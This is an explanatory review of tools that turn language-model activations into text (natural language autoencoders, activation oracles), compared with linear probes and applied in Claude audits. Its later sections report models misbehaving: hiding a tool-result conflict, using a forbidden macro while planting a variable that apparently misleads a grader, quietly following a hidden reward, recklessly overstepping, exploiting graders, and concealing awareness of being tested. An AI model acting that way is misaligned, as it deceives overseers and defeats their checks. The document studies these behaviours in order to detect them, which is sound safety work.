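The NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluated reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8. The score grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so going from 400 to 800 steps added about as much as going from 100 to 200. Other NLAs have similar scores. For Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, kitft's *nla-qwen2.5-7b-L20-av* reports 0.752 on the mixture of web text and chats used for training. ceselder's *Qwen3.6-27B Natural Language Autoencoder (NLA)* reports an increase from 0.53 to about 0.78 over 800 steps of reinforcement learning.

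### How to read a description

Descriptions have a recognisable layout, which probably comes from the warm start. The open-model NLAs that Anthropic released for Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B usually write two paragraphs about the wider context, then a third about the token at which the activation was computed. This matches the prompt for Claude's summaries, which specifies a final item about the very end of the passage.

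Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, give an example from an NLA for Qwen3-8B. The source text announces a university event. It mentions Cornell gift cards for the winner and recognition for students who have completed three years of Korean. It breaks off just after saying that the Korean Language Program would like to "raise awareness of". The description contains the following claims, among others:

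| Claim in the description | What the text contains |
|---|---|
| A university event promotes Korean language classes | An event of this kind |
| The setting is UC Berkeley, or Loyola in Chicago | Cornell |
| The text includes "We hope this event raises awareness of" | The same idea in other words |
| The last token is part of "the awareness of" | "awareness of", without "the" |
| The next words will be about Korean culture, language learning or international students | Nothing yet; this is a prediction |

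The general picture is right, but the names are wrong and the quotation is invented. Such errors are common, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read descriptions mainly for themes and give more weight to claims that recur at neighbouring tokens. Repetition within a description can also help separate its main subject from stray details. In the description of the carrot couplet, "rabbit" appears in all five paragraphs, while the invented white jacket appears only once.

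The prediction in the last row may be the most useful part for an auditor, because it could reveal something the model hasn't written yet. It is also the hardest part to check, because the verbalizer could have guessed it from the topic, as with the rhyme.

### What training and reading cost

Reinforcement learning for Gemma 3 27B raised the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71. It took 1.5 days on two machines with eight H100 GPUs each, or 576 GPU-hours, not counting the warm start. By comparison, Karvonen and colleagues trained an activation oracle for the much larger Llama 3.3 70B in about 90 GPU-hours.

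Researchers do not always have to train a new NLA for each version of a model. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found that an NLA trained for one model also worked on lightly fine-tuned versions of it, with little loss of FVE. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw the same with Claude models, though they did not test it carefully.

Reading activations also takes a lot of compute. The verbalizer writes about 500 tokens per activation, so describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript would mean generating about 5 million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this impractical for much longer transcripts. This seriously limits audits, which often involve longer transcripts, because auditors have to choose which parts to read and could miss the relevant ones.

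*NLA explanations can be shortened without harming* describes NLAs for Qwen3-8B whose reward includes a penalty for each token. A penalty of 0.002 made descriptions about 40% shorter and lowered FVE by only 0.015. Much of the usual text therefore adds little to the reconstruction, although a person might still find some of it useful.

### Independent versions of the idea

Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt, two AI safety researchers, proposed a similar architecture in 2023 and called it a Consistency Lens. Kit Fraser-Taliente later came up with the original NLA method during a fellowship at Anthropic. Chalnev independently developed a closely related method, which the Anthropic team learned of while writing their paper.

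Chalnev's version, Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles, reads the middle layer of Qwen3-8B. It follows the same two stages but uses no summaries by another model. In the warm start, the verbalizer trains on about 50,000 examples of the tasks used for activation oracles, which are answering LatentQA questions and predicting nearby tokens. In the second stage, 4,000 steps of GRPO reward descriptions that lead to a reconstruction with high cosine similarity to the original activation. The KL penalty keeps the text close to what the unmodified Qwen would write, rather than what the warm-started verbalizer would write.

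The reconstructions reached a cosine similarity of about 0.8 with the original activations, which corresponds to a squared error of 0.4 for vectors of length 1. To test whether the descriptions were specific, Chalnev generated one for each of 1,000 activations and turned each description back into a vector. The closest of the 1,000 originals was the one described 95.7% of the time. As Chalnev notes, this mostly confirms that the round trip from activation to text and back works. Two models that shared a private code could also pass the test.

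The verbalizer did worse on other tests. It could not identify the language of a text until Chalnev added multilingual text to the training data, which raised accuracy from near chance to around 80%. On sums such as "4 * 7 =", it mostly produced numbers like 5, 10 or 12, whatever the answer. Yet a linear probe on the activations could predict the first digit of the answer perfectly on problems of medium difficulty. In this case, training for reconstruction did not get the verbalizer to report information that the activation contained and that an auditor might want.

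### Reading more layers and positions

An ordinary NLA receives one activation from one layer, so it can miss information that is easier to read elsewhere in the model. Bazzani and Mossing tried several ways to give it more information. Their baseline is an NLA for layer 24 of Qwen3-8B, trained for 500 steps of GRPO. They trained three copies of each main variant to see how much the results varied by chance.

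The researchers had noticed that this NLA sometimes did better with activations from layers it hadn't been trained on. For six of the Taboo models, which give hints about a secret word without stating it, the NLA's descriptions revealed the word more often when it received activations from an earlier layer. An earlier layer also gave better results in a second test, in which the researchers add a steering vector for a concept at layer 12 and check whether the description mentions the concept.

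The multilayer NLA receives 28 activations from the same position, one from each of layers 8 to 35. The reconstructor still rebuilds only layer 24, since rebuilding more layers brought no clear benefit. Compared with the baseline, this NLA was better at finding both the secret words and the added concepts, and did about as well or better on the other tests. The improvement on added concepts is unsurprising, because the input now includes the layer where the researchers added them.

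**Attention pooling.** The next variant also receives a summary of all earlier positions. A small attention layer, trained together with the verbalizer, computes a weighted sum of the earlier layer-24 activations:

$$c_t = \sum_{s<t} a_{ts}\,W_V h_{24}(s), \qquad a_{ts} = \mathrm{softmax}_s\big(\tau \cos(h_{24}(t),\, W_K h_{24}(s))\big)$$

The matrices $W_K$ and $W_V$ and the number $\tau$ are learned. Earlier positions get more weight if their activations, after multiplication by $W_K$, point in a similar direction to the current one. The resulting vector $c_t$ becomes a 29th input. Adding it helped date prose to one of three periods between 1700 and 1920, but made little difference elsewhere. Clues to a book's age are probably spread over many words, so one would expect such a summary to help there.

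Bazzani and Mossing also tried providing the activations from 12 consecutive positions. This helped with dating too, but the descriptions then copied long strings from the source, averaging 11.2 consecutive matching tokens, compared with 2.8 for the baseline. A reconstructor given only the last 12 tokens of the source text instead of a description reached an FVE of 0.64, compared with about 0.8 for the full NLA. So copying the text can get much of the reward, although scores on the other tests didn't drop noticeably.

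**Mean-pooled windows.** To make long transcripts cheaper to read, the multiscale NLA can describe the average of several neighbouring activations. It first rescales each activation to length 1, which gives a vector $u_\ell(s)$ for layer $\ell$ and position $s$. For a window of $w$ tokens ending at position $t$, its input from that layer is then

$$\frac{u_\ell(t-w+1) + \dots + u_\ell(t-1) + u_\ell(t)}{w}$$

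If each description covered a window of 64 tokens, a 10,000-token transcript would need 157 descriptions instead of 10,000. Three-quarters of the training examples used single activations, and the rest used windows of 4, 16, 64 or 256 tokens.

Averaging over a window of 64 tokens reduces a signal found at only one position to 1/64 of its strength. A signal present throughout the window keeps its full strength, while unrelated details of single tokens tend to cancel out. In one test, the Taboo models' secret word was most readable at the start of the assistant's reply, so wider windows made it harder to find. In another, Qwen had made up a fact or a status report because a tool was broken. Signs of fabrication ran through the whole invented passage, so wider windows made them easier to find until the window became longer than the passage.

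With wide windows, the multiscale NLA found secret words and added concepts more often than a multilayer NLA trained only on single activations. It was also better at finding secret words in single activations, but Bazzani and Mossing don't know why. Someone who doesn't know how long a sign will last would probably have to try several window sizes, which would reduce the saving.

Bazzani and Mossing combined multilayer input and attention pooling with a short final stage that rewards true claims. The combination beat the baseline on most of their tests. However, none of the changes helped with guessing the age of a blog's author or telling whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. The activations may contain little information about either.

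### When more training stops helping

As training continued, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' NLAs for three Claude models improved on five tests with known answers. Some gains were small, such as the Claude Opus 4.6 NLA's rise from 83% to 86% on a classification test. A model with the full source text would probably do well on all five tests, so the improvement mostly shows that the descriptions captured more of the text's content.

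Bazzani and Mossing found a less consistent pattern on tests closer to auditing. Every score improved over the first 100 steps. After that, the NLAs kept getting better at finding secret words and added concepts, but they got worse at estimating when prose was written and at naming a technique Qwen might have used to solve a maths problem without writing out the steps. The reconstructions improved throughout.

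One explanation is that descriptions have limited space. If quoting a phrase from the problem improves the reconstruction more than naming a mathematical technique, further training will favour the phrase. FVE is therefore a poor guide to when to stop training. A better way to choose an NLA for audits is to test checkpoints from different points in training on tasks that resemble those audits.

### From descriptions to answers

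An NLA can answer a specific question, such as whether the model thinks it is being tested, only if its description happens to mention the subject. But learning to describe activations might help it learn to answer questions about them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning the verbalizer for Claude Opus 4.6 on the LatentQA dataset, starting from four points in the verbalizer's training.

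All four versions did better than a copy of Opus 4.6 that had only the LatentQA training. However, more reinforcement learning didn't reliably improve the answers, and the verbalizer from the end of the warm start sometimes did best. Most of the benefit may therefore come from practice with activations as input, which the warm start already provides.

A form of preparation that needs fewer resources often worked about as well. It trains the model to reproduce the 1 to 50 tokens before an activation, much like the context prediction task for activation oracles. But on a test about hints in a chain of thought, models trained on two or three million of these examples tried to reproduce the preceding text instead of answering the question.

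These differences are not very firm. Simple rewording of a question moved scores by about 10% in either direction, and the models sometimes gave confident answers that had nothing to do with the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that an NLA is not currently the most practical starting point for a question-answering reader. They suggest mixing questions into the reinforcement learning stage, so that one model learns to describe activations and answer questions about them.

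## What can these readers find that a linear probe cannot?

A linear probe gives one number about one property, which somebody has to choose in advance and illustrate with labelled examples. A reader could also answer questions that nobody chose beforehand, work on tasks for which no labels exist, or decode information that no weighted sum of an activation's entries can pick out. There is good evidence for the first two abilities, but much weaker evidence that readers decode anything that a probe trained on enough labels would miss.

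### Questions nobody chose in advance

Pan and colleagues note that probes don't apply to their persona test, in which the reader must identify whom the target model is pretending to be. A researcher could train a probe to choose among the 25 names, but would have to know the names first, and the probe would assign any other persona to one of the 25. The LatentQA reader had seen none of the names in training.

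Karvonen and colleagues tested this flexibility with seven yes-or-no tasks left out of their oracles' training, such as whether a headline is about Barack Obama or whether a sentence is in a given language. Each oracle received a single activation from near the end of the text. The oracles generalised to these tasks, while untrained copies of the same models scored close to chance. A probe could handle any of the seven tasks, but it would need labelled examples for each one, whereas an oracle needs only a one-sentence question.

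However, an oracle usually produces an answer whether or not the activation contains one. Low accuracy on held-out examples shows that a probe has failed, but nobody can measure an oracle's accuracy on a question without labelled answers. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* reports an experiment in which a language model judged 49.4% of an oracle's answers about chains of thought to be vague or generic. The oracle did better when it could choose from four options, identifying the kind of change in reasoning 66% of the time. A language model given only the text of the same few tokens scored 47%, but the test had just 15 questions.

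### Tasks without labels

Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models on biographies of 100 fictional people, but couldn't fit probes for comparison because often only three to five people shared a given favourite food or sport. The oracles didn't need labelled examples of these facts. On yes-or-no questions, such as whether Maria Silva's favourite sport is hockey, the oracles for Llama and Qwen did better than the fine-tuned models they were reading, which were right only about 55% of the time. But the same models answered more than 80% of open-ended questions correctly, far more than the oracles did, so asking the model directly usually worked better. The lack of labels was probably not the only obstacle for probes, since other researchers' probes reached only 25% accuracy on a related dataset with enough examples to fit them.

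*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* reports that probes trained with labels identified a Taboo model's secret word from an average of its activations more than 98% of the time, compared with 16.7% for guessing. This held at all three layers tested, and even when the conversation was unrelated to the secret. The activations therefore reliably indicate which secret a model keeps, including in some settings where the logit lens did not rank the word highly.

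But the probes only had to tell six known classes apart, five of which were Taboo models. They could have relied on any trace that fine-tuning left in the activations, even one unrelated to the word's meaning, and they couldn't have named a word outside those five. An oracle scored much lower, 21% on another set of Taboo models, but it had the much harder task of producing the word without a list, which is also the task an auditor faces.

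An NLA needs neither labels nor a question, which matters most for things like a planned rhyme or an unstated suspicion of being tested.

### Information that isn't stored linearly

Suppose an activation has an entry $a$ that is 1 if a statement is true and 0 if it is false, and an entry $b$ that is 1 if the model is about to call the statement true. An auditor wants to know whether the two disagree, because the model would then be about to say something false. This is the exclusive or (XOR) of $a$ and $b$. A linear classifier reports a mismatch whenever $w_1 a + w_2 b + c > 0$, so it would have to satisfy four conditions:

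$$c \le 0, \qquad w_1 + c > 0, \qquad w_2 + c > 0, \qquad w_1 + w_2 + c \le 0$$

Adding the two middle conditions gives $w_1 + w_2 + 2c > 0$, and adding the other two gives $w_1 + w_2 + 2c \le 0$. Both can't hold, so no choice of weights gets all four cases right. Three is possible, for example with $w_1 = w_2 = 1$ and $c = -0.5$:

| Statement is true ($a$) | Model calls it true ($b$) | Mismatch? | Linear classifier |
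|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | No | No |
| 0 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| 1 | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| 1 | 1 | No | Yes (wrong) |

If all four cases are equally common, the usual way of fitting a probe does even worse, because it sets both weights to zero and gives every case a probability of one half.

A reader built from a language model has many nonlinear layers and could easily compute the mismatch. So could a far smaller network, since one nonlinear unit is enough:

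$$a + b - 2\max(0,\; a + b - 1)$$

This equals 1 when exactly one of the entries is 1, and 0 otherwise. Someone with labels could therefore train a small nonlinear probe instead of a language model.

If the target model has computed the mismatch itself, one of its MLPs may have added the result to the residual stream as a separate direction, which a linear probe can find. Otherwise, a reader that reports the mismatch is inferring it from two facts in the activation, and the target model may never make that inference. The report could still be useful to an auditor, but it would be wrong to say that the target model had detected the mismatch.

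No experiment seems to show a reader using nonlinearly stored information. Such an experiment would need a property that the reader can identify but a well-fitted linear probe on the same activations can't, and that the reader couldn't infer from text it recovered from those activations. Pan and colleagues suspect that social bias is stored nonlinearly. When they tried to make Llama 3 8B less biased, a method based on linear directions increased the average gap in log-probability between stereotyped and other sentences from 4.05 to 4.38, while steering through their reader reduced it to 3.70. But the methods differ in several other ways, and Pan and colleagues didn't test whether nonlinear storage explains the result.

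Bauer and colleagues trained oracles specifically on a set of hard tasks about chains of thought, and the oracles consistently matched linear probes but never significantly exceeded them. This is some evidence against the idea that oracles often use nonlinearly stored information, since we would then expect them to outperform the probes on at least some of these tasks.

### A ceiling on what a description can add

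For facts that the transcript settles, there is a limit on what any method of reading activations can contribute. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves it using mutual information, $I(Y;X)$, which measures how much learning $X$ reduces uncertainty about $Y$. Let $T$ be the transcript so far, $h$ an activation computed from it, and $Z$ a description of that activation. Let $Y$ be whether some claim is true, where the transcript alone determines the answer. Then

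$$I(Y;Z) \;\le\; I(Y;h) \;\le\; I(Y;T) = H(Y)$$

Here $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about $Y$ before reading anything. The equality holds because the complete transcript leaves no uncertainty about $Y$. The inequalities follow from the data-processing inequality, because the model computes $h$ from the transcript and the verbalizer writes $Z$ from $h$ alone. Neither step can add information about $Y$ that its input lacks. The proof assumes that the model's weights are independent of the conversation.

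For a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers, $H(Y)$ is 1 bit. If the activation $h$ at one position retains only 0.4 bits about the answer, neither a verbalizer's description nor a probe's score can carry more than that, because both are computed from $h$. A reader can do better than a probe only by extracting more of those 0.4 bits or by presenting them in a more useful form.

The ceiling doesn't cover facts that depend on the model's weights, such as a secret learned in fine-tuning. Denamganaï shows that someone who knew the weights could, in principle, compute from the transcript anything they could learn from the activations. But the activations also carry information about the weights, so someone who doesn't know the weights can learn more from the activations than from the transcript alone.

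Both results are about information, not the work needed to extract it. The prompt "Is 8,051 prime?" determines the answer, so an activation can't add information about it. But most people can't tell at a glance that 8,051 is 83 × 97. If a model has found the factors, a description that mentions them is helpful even though it adds no information to the prompt. Denamganaï makes the general point that a description could make a fact easier to use than the activation did, but can't contain more information about it.

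### Facts about an author that a small model doesn't report

Bazzani and Mossing tested whether descriptions help a limited observer in this way. They chose three facts that a model might use to predict text but that chat training probably doesn't teach it to report:

- the age group of a blog's author, out of three, for 901 posts
- the period in which someone wrote a passage of prose, out of three between 1700 and 1920, for 996 excerpts
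- the native language of the person who wrote an English essay, out of nine, for 849 essays

They removed documents that stated or directly implied the answer. An NLA then described Qwen3-8B's activations at four to eight random positions in each remaining document. Qwen3-8B had to name the age group, period or language from either the document or these descriptions. Because a model's answers can depend on the question's wording, they tried 32 phrasings. Qwen3-8B was more accurate with the descriptions than with the document for almost every phrasing.

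Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen from the text alone, although it did less well on the age of blog authors than on the other two facts. So the text contained the evidence, and Qwen failed to use it. This fits the ceiling. A text gives evidence of its author's age without settling it, but the activation still depends on the author only through the text, unless Qwen remembers the passage from training, which is possible for old books.

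The result is good evidence that descriptions can make information easier to use. However, the more capable Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the summaries for the verbalizer's warm start. Those summaries could well have mentioned an author's period or background, so the verbalizer may have learned partly from Claude what to mention. A copy of Qwen trained to write the same summaries directly from the text would be a useful comparison. Bazzani and Mossing also didn't report linear probes for these facts, although they had the labels to fit them, so the tests don't show an advantage over probes.

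An auditor with a stronger model available may get better results by giving it the text. No stronger model is available for auditing the most capable models, so the comparison with Qwen is more relevant to them than it first seems.

### Maths without written steps

One evaluation tested whether descriptions of activations reveal the intermediate steps when a model solves a problem without writing them down. The researchers had Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B immediately answer about 900 competition problems, roughly 600 for American middle schools and 300 for Hungarian high schools. They then used the open NLA for each model to describe the activation just before the answer.

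One of the best descriptions was Gemma's for the slope of the line through (6, 9) and (−1, −5), which gave the formula, the intermediate value 14/7 and the answer, 2. Most descriptions were much less clear, and Qwen's were of little use. The table shows the results for Gemma and Llama on the 123 easiest problems, of which each model solved 45.

| The description contains | Gemma, right answers | Gemma, wrong answers | Llama, right answers | Llama, wrong answers |
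|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's answer, possibly among others | 84% | 47% | 78% | 38% |
| The model's answer as the clear favourite | 42% | 0% | 44% | 10% |
| At least a hint of steps leading to it | 76% | 14% | 60% | 21% |
| A reasonably coherent line of reasoning | 16% | 1% | 16% | 0% |

The gap between right and wrong answers is worrying because the descriptions almost never explained why a model went wrong, which is what an auditor would most like to know. We would also expect this gap if the verbalizer inferred the problem and a likely answer from the activation and then invented the steps itself, since it is easier to invent a solution that leads to the right answer than to a wrong one.

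Other checks didn't rule this out. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote fake descriptions from the problem statement alone, the best of ten produced reconstructions as good as the real description did. In a separate test, an activation oracle for Qwen3-8B received activations from the problem text and wrote convincing solutions just as often when Qwen had got the problem badly wrong.

The description seemed to explain one wrong answer. When asked for the smallest $n$ for which $2^n + 1$ and $2^n - 1$ are both composite, Gemma answered 561 instead of 6. The description mentioned Carmichael numbers, which are composite numbers that pass a common test for primes, and 561 is the smallest. The researchers edited the mistake out of the description, turned the change into a steering vector, and got Gemma to answer 6. However, across 65 problems, steering with the problem's own vector led to the right answer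 11 times, and steering with another problem's vector did so 10 times. Gemma's answers seem so unstable that even an unrelated vector can sometimes correct them.

A rough comparison with probes gives weak evidence of nonlinear decoding. At the layer that the NLA reads, its descriptions often contained Gemma's answer, but linear probes could not predict the answer's first token any better than always guessing "1", which was right 35% of the time. At the last layer, probes reached about 80%. The evidence is weak because the probes had few examples to learn from and the verbalizer could have calculated some answers itself.

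Bazzani and Mossing's maths test, on 4,913 problems, doesn't settle the matter either, because their judge accepts a technique if the model could plausibly have used it, even if it didn't.

### Where probes do better

When the property is known and there are enough labels, a linear probe usually does at least as well as these readers. The table lists the main comparisons, some of which were made under very unequal conditions.

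| Task | Probe | Reader | Main problem with the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about a named thing, average of six relations | 38% | 70% (LatentQA reader) | The probes read an older model |
| An athlete's position | 76% | 65% (LatentQA reader) | The same |
| Whether an answer is sycophantic | 0.77 AUROC | 0.60 AUROC (oracle) | The probe's score comes from its training data |
| Hard tasks about chains of thought | About equal | About equal (oracle) | The oracle had extra training on these tasks |

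*Current activation oracles are hard to use* tested whether an oracle could detect sycophancy. In the sycophantic cases, Qwen3 32B changed its answer to a moral question when the user hinted at a preference, and its chain of thought didn't mention the hint. An oracle given the whole reply could barely tell these cases from normal ones. A linear probe did better, but its advantage is uncertain because it may have memorised its training examples.

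Arithmetic is a clearer case. Chalnev's linear probe could predict the first digit of an answer that the NLA's descriptions got wrong. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* found a similar weakness in an oracle, which kept answering "10" and "12" whether the correct answer was 138 or −8,369. Denamganaï reports a linear probe that could detect whether a hint had caused a model's answer, but the text from each of three readers contained little of this information.

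Probes also need far less computation. For a vector with 4,096 entries, a probe needs about 8,000 arithmetic operations. A reader with 8 billion parameters needs roughly 16 billion operations for every token it processes, about two million times as many. A company could run a probe on every token of every conversation, which would be unrealistic with an oracle or an NLA.

A probe's score is also easier to act on, because someone can measure on labelled examples how often a given threshold leads to false alarms and choose the threshold accordingly. Karvonen and colleagues didn't train their oracles to express uncertainty, and found that they often guess when they have little information. Bauer and colleagues recommend asking the same question ten times and keeping an answer only if at least eight of the ten agree. On the Taboo task, this raised the share of answers that were correct from 46.6%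 to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of cases still had an answer. That might be acceptable for an auditor looking for one secret word, who needs only a single reliable answer, but not for a monitor that has to judge every conversation.

Bauer and colleagues conclude that oracles are best suited to complex, open-ended questions, such as why a model is abandoning an approach, but that reading the chain of thought often gives the same insight. In an informal test by Karvonen and colleagues, asking the target model follow-up questions worked about as well as using an oracle. The model, Qwen3-8B, had described the film *Her* and got three of fourteen details wrong. The oracle flagged three statements as doubtful, two of which were wrong.

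## What have these readers found in model audits?

Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, its researchers used an NLA to investigate behaviour they couldn't explain. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had no labels to compare the NLA's descriptions with, so they treated the descriptions as hypotheses and looked for other ways to check them, such as searching the training data.

### Unexplained behaviour in Claude models

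Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. One prompt that got a Russian reply mentioned vodka. That word does not seem to have been the cue, because the descriptions of the model's activations referred to Russian before the model reached it, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne".

They then counted how often each language was mentioned in the descriptions for five transcripts, in which the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. The eventual language appeared in the descriptions well before the reply began, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero. The model seemed to have inferred, from very little evidence, that English was not the user's first language.

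This suggested that someone had translated the prompts in some training examples into English but left the replies in the original language. A model trained on such examples would learn to look for hints of the user's "real" language. The researchers later found training data like this. This is probably their most convincing case study, because the descriptions led to a specific, correct prediction about something outside the model. An activation oracle might have been less useful here, because someone would first have had to think of asking whether the model took the user for a Russian speaker, and the oracle could then have guessed "yes" from the question.

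In another case, Opus 4.6 had to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict, although its instructions were to report results accurately. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then relied on its own answer. Deception appeared in the descriptions only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers think it noticed the discrepancy then and had not planned to deceive anyone.

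They checked this with an attribution graph, which uses gradients to estimate how much each sparse autoencoder feature contributed to a particular output. Features for "ends in 91" were active while the model read the problem, and they influenced the answer more than the "ends in 92" feature that was active at the tool's output. This is good evidence that the model had calculated the answer in advance. But the graph doesn't show whether the model meant to deceive the user, so that part of the explanation depends on the descriptions alone.

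A third case comes from the audit of Claude Mythos Preview. During training, the model had to complete a task without using macros. It used one anyway and added a variable indicating that no macro had been used. The descriptions mentioned a grader and presented the variable as a way to mislead it, although the model wrote nothing about a grader or misleading one. But the variable looks suspicious in itself, so the verbalizer might have inferred the motive from the code.

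To study this kind of reasoning in a more controlled setting, the researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but included a line of code in the system prompt that rewarded even ones. The model almost always chose an even number and never mentioned the reward, though the reward did appear in the descriptions of its activations. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in those descriptions, used the reconstructor to turn the edit into a steering vector, and added the vector at a single token of the system prompt. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did with a random vector.

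This is better evidence than the couplet experiment, where the edited description contained the word "mouse" and steering might just have made that word more likely. Here, the edit changed the part of the description about the reward, and the model's choice of number changed accordingly. However, the original behaviour depends on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

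### Does the model know it is being tested?

Safety tests are informative only if models behave in them as they would in real use. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model learns that an engineer plans to replace it and that he is having an affair, so it could blackmail him. In one transcript, Opus 4.6 declined to do so and wrote nothing about being tested, but a description of its activations included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

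To measure how common this is, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript, leaving out tool calls. The NLA described the activation at each token, and a language model grader decided whether the description showed awareness of being evaluated. One such description was enough to count the transcript as showing awareness. The grader had to accept phrases like "this is a safety evaluation context" but reject those that only noted the format, such as a reference to an Indian chemistry exam. Two of the researchers labelled 186 descriptions by hand, and the grader agreed with them on 97%.

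Agreement of 97% would not be enough by itself, because a single error can flag a whole transcript. If the grader wrongly flags a share $p$ of descriptions, and its errors are independent, the chance of flagging a transcript by mistake is

$$1 - (1 - p)^{50}$$

This is about 40% when $p$ is 1% and about 5% when $p$ is 0.1%. Results on real conversations are therefore an important check. According to Anthropic, the method flagged less than 1% of ordinary claude.ai conversations, so false alarms seem to be very rare there. It also flagged 2 of 50 internal transcripts from Claude Code, the company's coding tool, but both were about designing evaluations.

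The researchers applied the measure to seven alignment and nine capability evaluations. It exceeded 5% on 10 of the 16, and on 7 of those 10 the model never wrote that it suspected a test. The rate was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark, and 16% on a test of whether the model takes destructive actions while coding. Some descriptions on SWE-bench named the benchmark.

Nobody can directly observe whether the model believes it is being tested, so the researchers checked whether the measure changed in response to three changes that should strengthen or weaken this belief. First, they compared evaluations with real use.

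The second was steering, in which the researchers made vectors from a prompt that says the model is being tested and a matched control prompt, then added them at every layer. On all six evaluations they tried, steering towards test awareness raised the measure and steering away lowered it, even on question sets where the model had never written about being tested. But the vectors also change the layer that the NLA reads, so the descriptions might mention a test even if the model had drawn no conclusion from the added signal. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the NLA can detect the concept of being tested than that the model believes it is being tested.

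The third change, which avoids this problem, was to make the prompts more realistic. Claude rewrote the user prompts of eleven evaluations. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab and wanted to know which one it was. The measure was lower or unchanged on all eleven, although several differences were within the noise. Some doubt remains, because the rewriting also removes exam-like wording, which the verbalizer might recover from the activation and comment on. Still, all three changes moved the measure in the expected direction, which would be surprising if it had nothing to do with what the model believes.

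The blackmail test was an exception, in that the model wrote about its suspicion more often than the NLA detected it. This is partly because 50 tokens are a small sample of a long response. If the only sign of suspicion were a 20-token passage in a response of 3,000 tokens, a random sample would miss it about 72% of the time. But even the descriptions of tokens right next to the written suspicion didn't mention it. A description that doesn't mention a test is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't suspect one.

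The threshold of one description in 50 is arbitrary, and sampling 100 tokens would probably give a higher rate for the same transcripts. The measure is therefore useful mainly for comparing evaluations or conditions, and a rate of 20% doesn't mean that the model thought it was being tested 20% of the time.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues see two problems with simply asking the model afterwards whether the transcript came from an evaluation. The model could notice clues that it had missed while responding, and it might not answer honestly. They accept that linear probes might also avoid both problems.

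### What later audits report

Anthropic also reports such findings in its system cards, which it publishes with new models. In the June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5, it reports that the model sometimes takes reckless actions to achieve a user's goals, and appears to be aware at the time that they are transgressive. Anthropic bases this on its interpretability analyses as a whole, which can include tools other than readers. It also found that the model was aware of being tested or graded at significant rates, and did not always write this down.

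According to a summary of the card by the company Digital Applied (2026), about 24% of training episodes on coding tasks with a high risk of gaming the grader showed hidden awareness of being graded, and in 6% the model was actively trying to exploit the grading. The awareness affected how the model presented its work more than the code itself.

For Mythos 5.2, released in November, Anthropic had an investigator with interpretability tools review each audit transcript and a judge score it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the investigator found evidence linking the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2 transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. These figures are not comparable with the rates for Opus 4.6, which come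 from different scenarios and a different grader.

cheema's main objection is that the card gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour. If the model would have made the same choices in real use, 43% is not very worrying, but if it behaved well because it suspected a test, the audit makes it look safer than it is. Steering against awareness and checking whether behaviour gets worse would help distinguish these cases, though steering can have side effects. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

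### An audit with a known answer

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested NLAs in an auditing game, using the version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that puts chocolate in every recipe. Its hidden motivation is reward-model sycophancy. It does whatever it believes will score well with reward models, which rate replies during training.

The model's makers first trained it on documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share. They then trained it to act on 47 of these biases and to hide this. To win, the auditor had to find out that the model had learned that its odd habits exploit known errors in reward models.

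The auditor was an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which the researchers chose because it had no knowledge of this auditing game. Depending on the condition, the agent could talk to the audited model, apply an NLA or an SAE to its activations, or search its training data. Another model graded the final reports, using a rubric that the researchers had adjusted until the grades matched their own judgement on 22 reports.

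Neither the NLA nor the SAE was trained on the invented documents. This made the test demanding, because in earlier work auditors using an SAE succeeded only when it had been trained on those documents.

| Training data the auditor could search | Effect of adding the NLA | Effect of adding the SAE |
|---|---|---|
| None | Win rate rose from under 3% to 12–15% | No reliable improvement |
| All stages of training | Win rate rose | No reliable improvement |
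| Pretraining documents only | No benefit | No reliable improvement |

When the auditor succeeded without access to training data, it typically got the model to show one of its quirks, such as putting chocolate in a recipe, and then applied the NLA across the reply. Some of the resulting text described the behaviour as an instance of known reward-model biases. The SAE had features for individual quirks, including chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connects them. The NLA did not significantly increase the number of quirks auditors found, so its main contribution was to reveal what the quirks had in common.

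Auditors who could search only the pretraining documents did better than those with all the data. They often searched for "reward model" and found the invented study almost immediately, while the others mostly looked at data from the later stages of training.

A win rate of 12–15% means most audits failed. At 13%, someone who ran ten independent audits would have about a 75% chance of at least one win, but would still have to work out which report was right.

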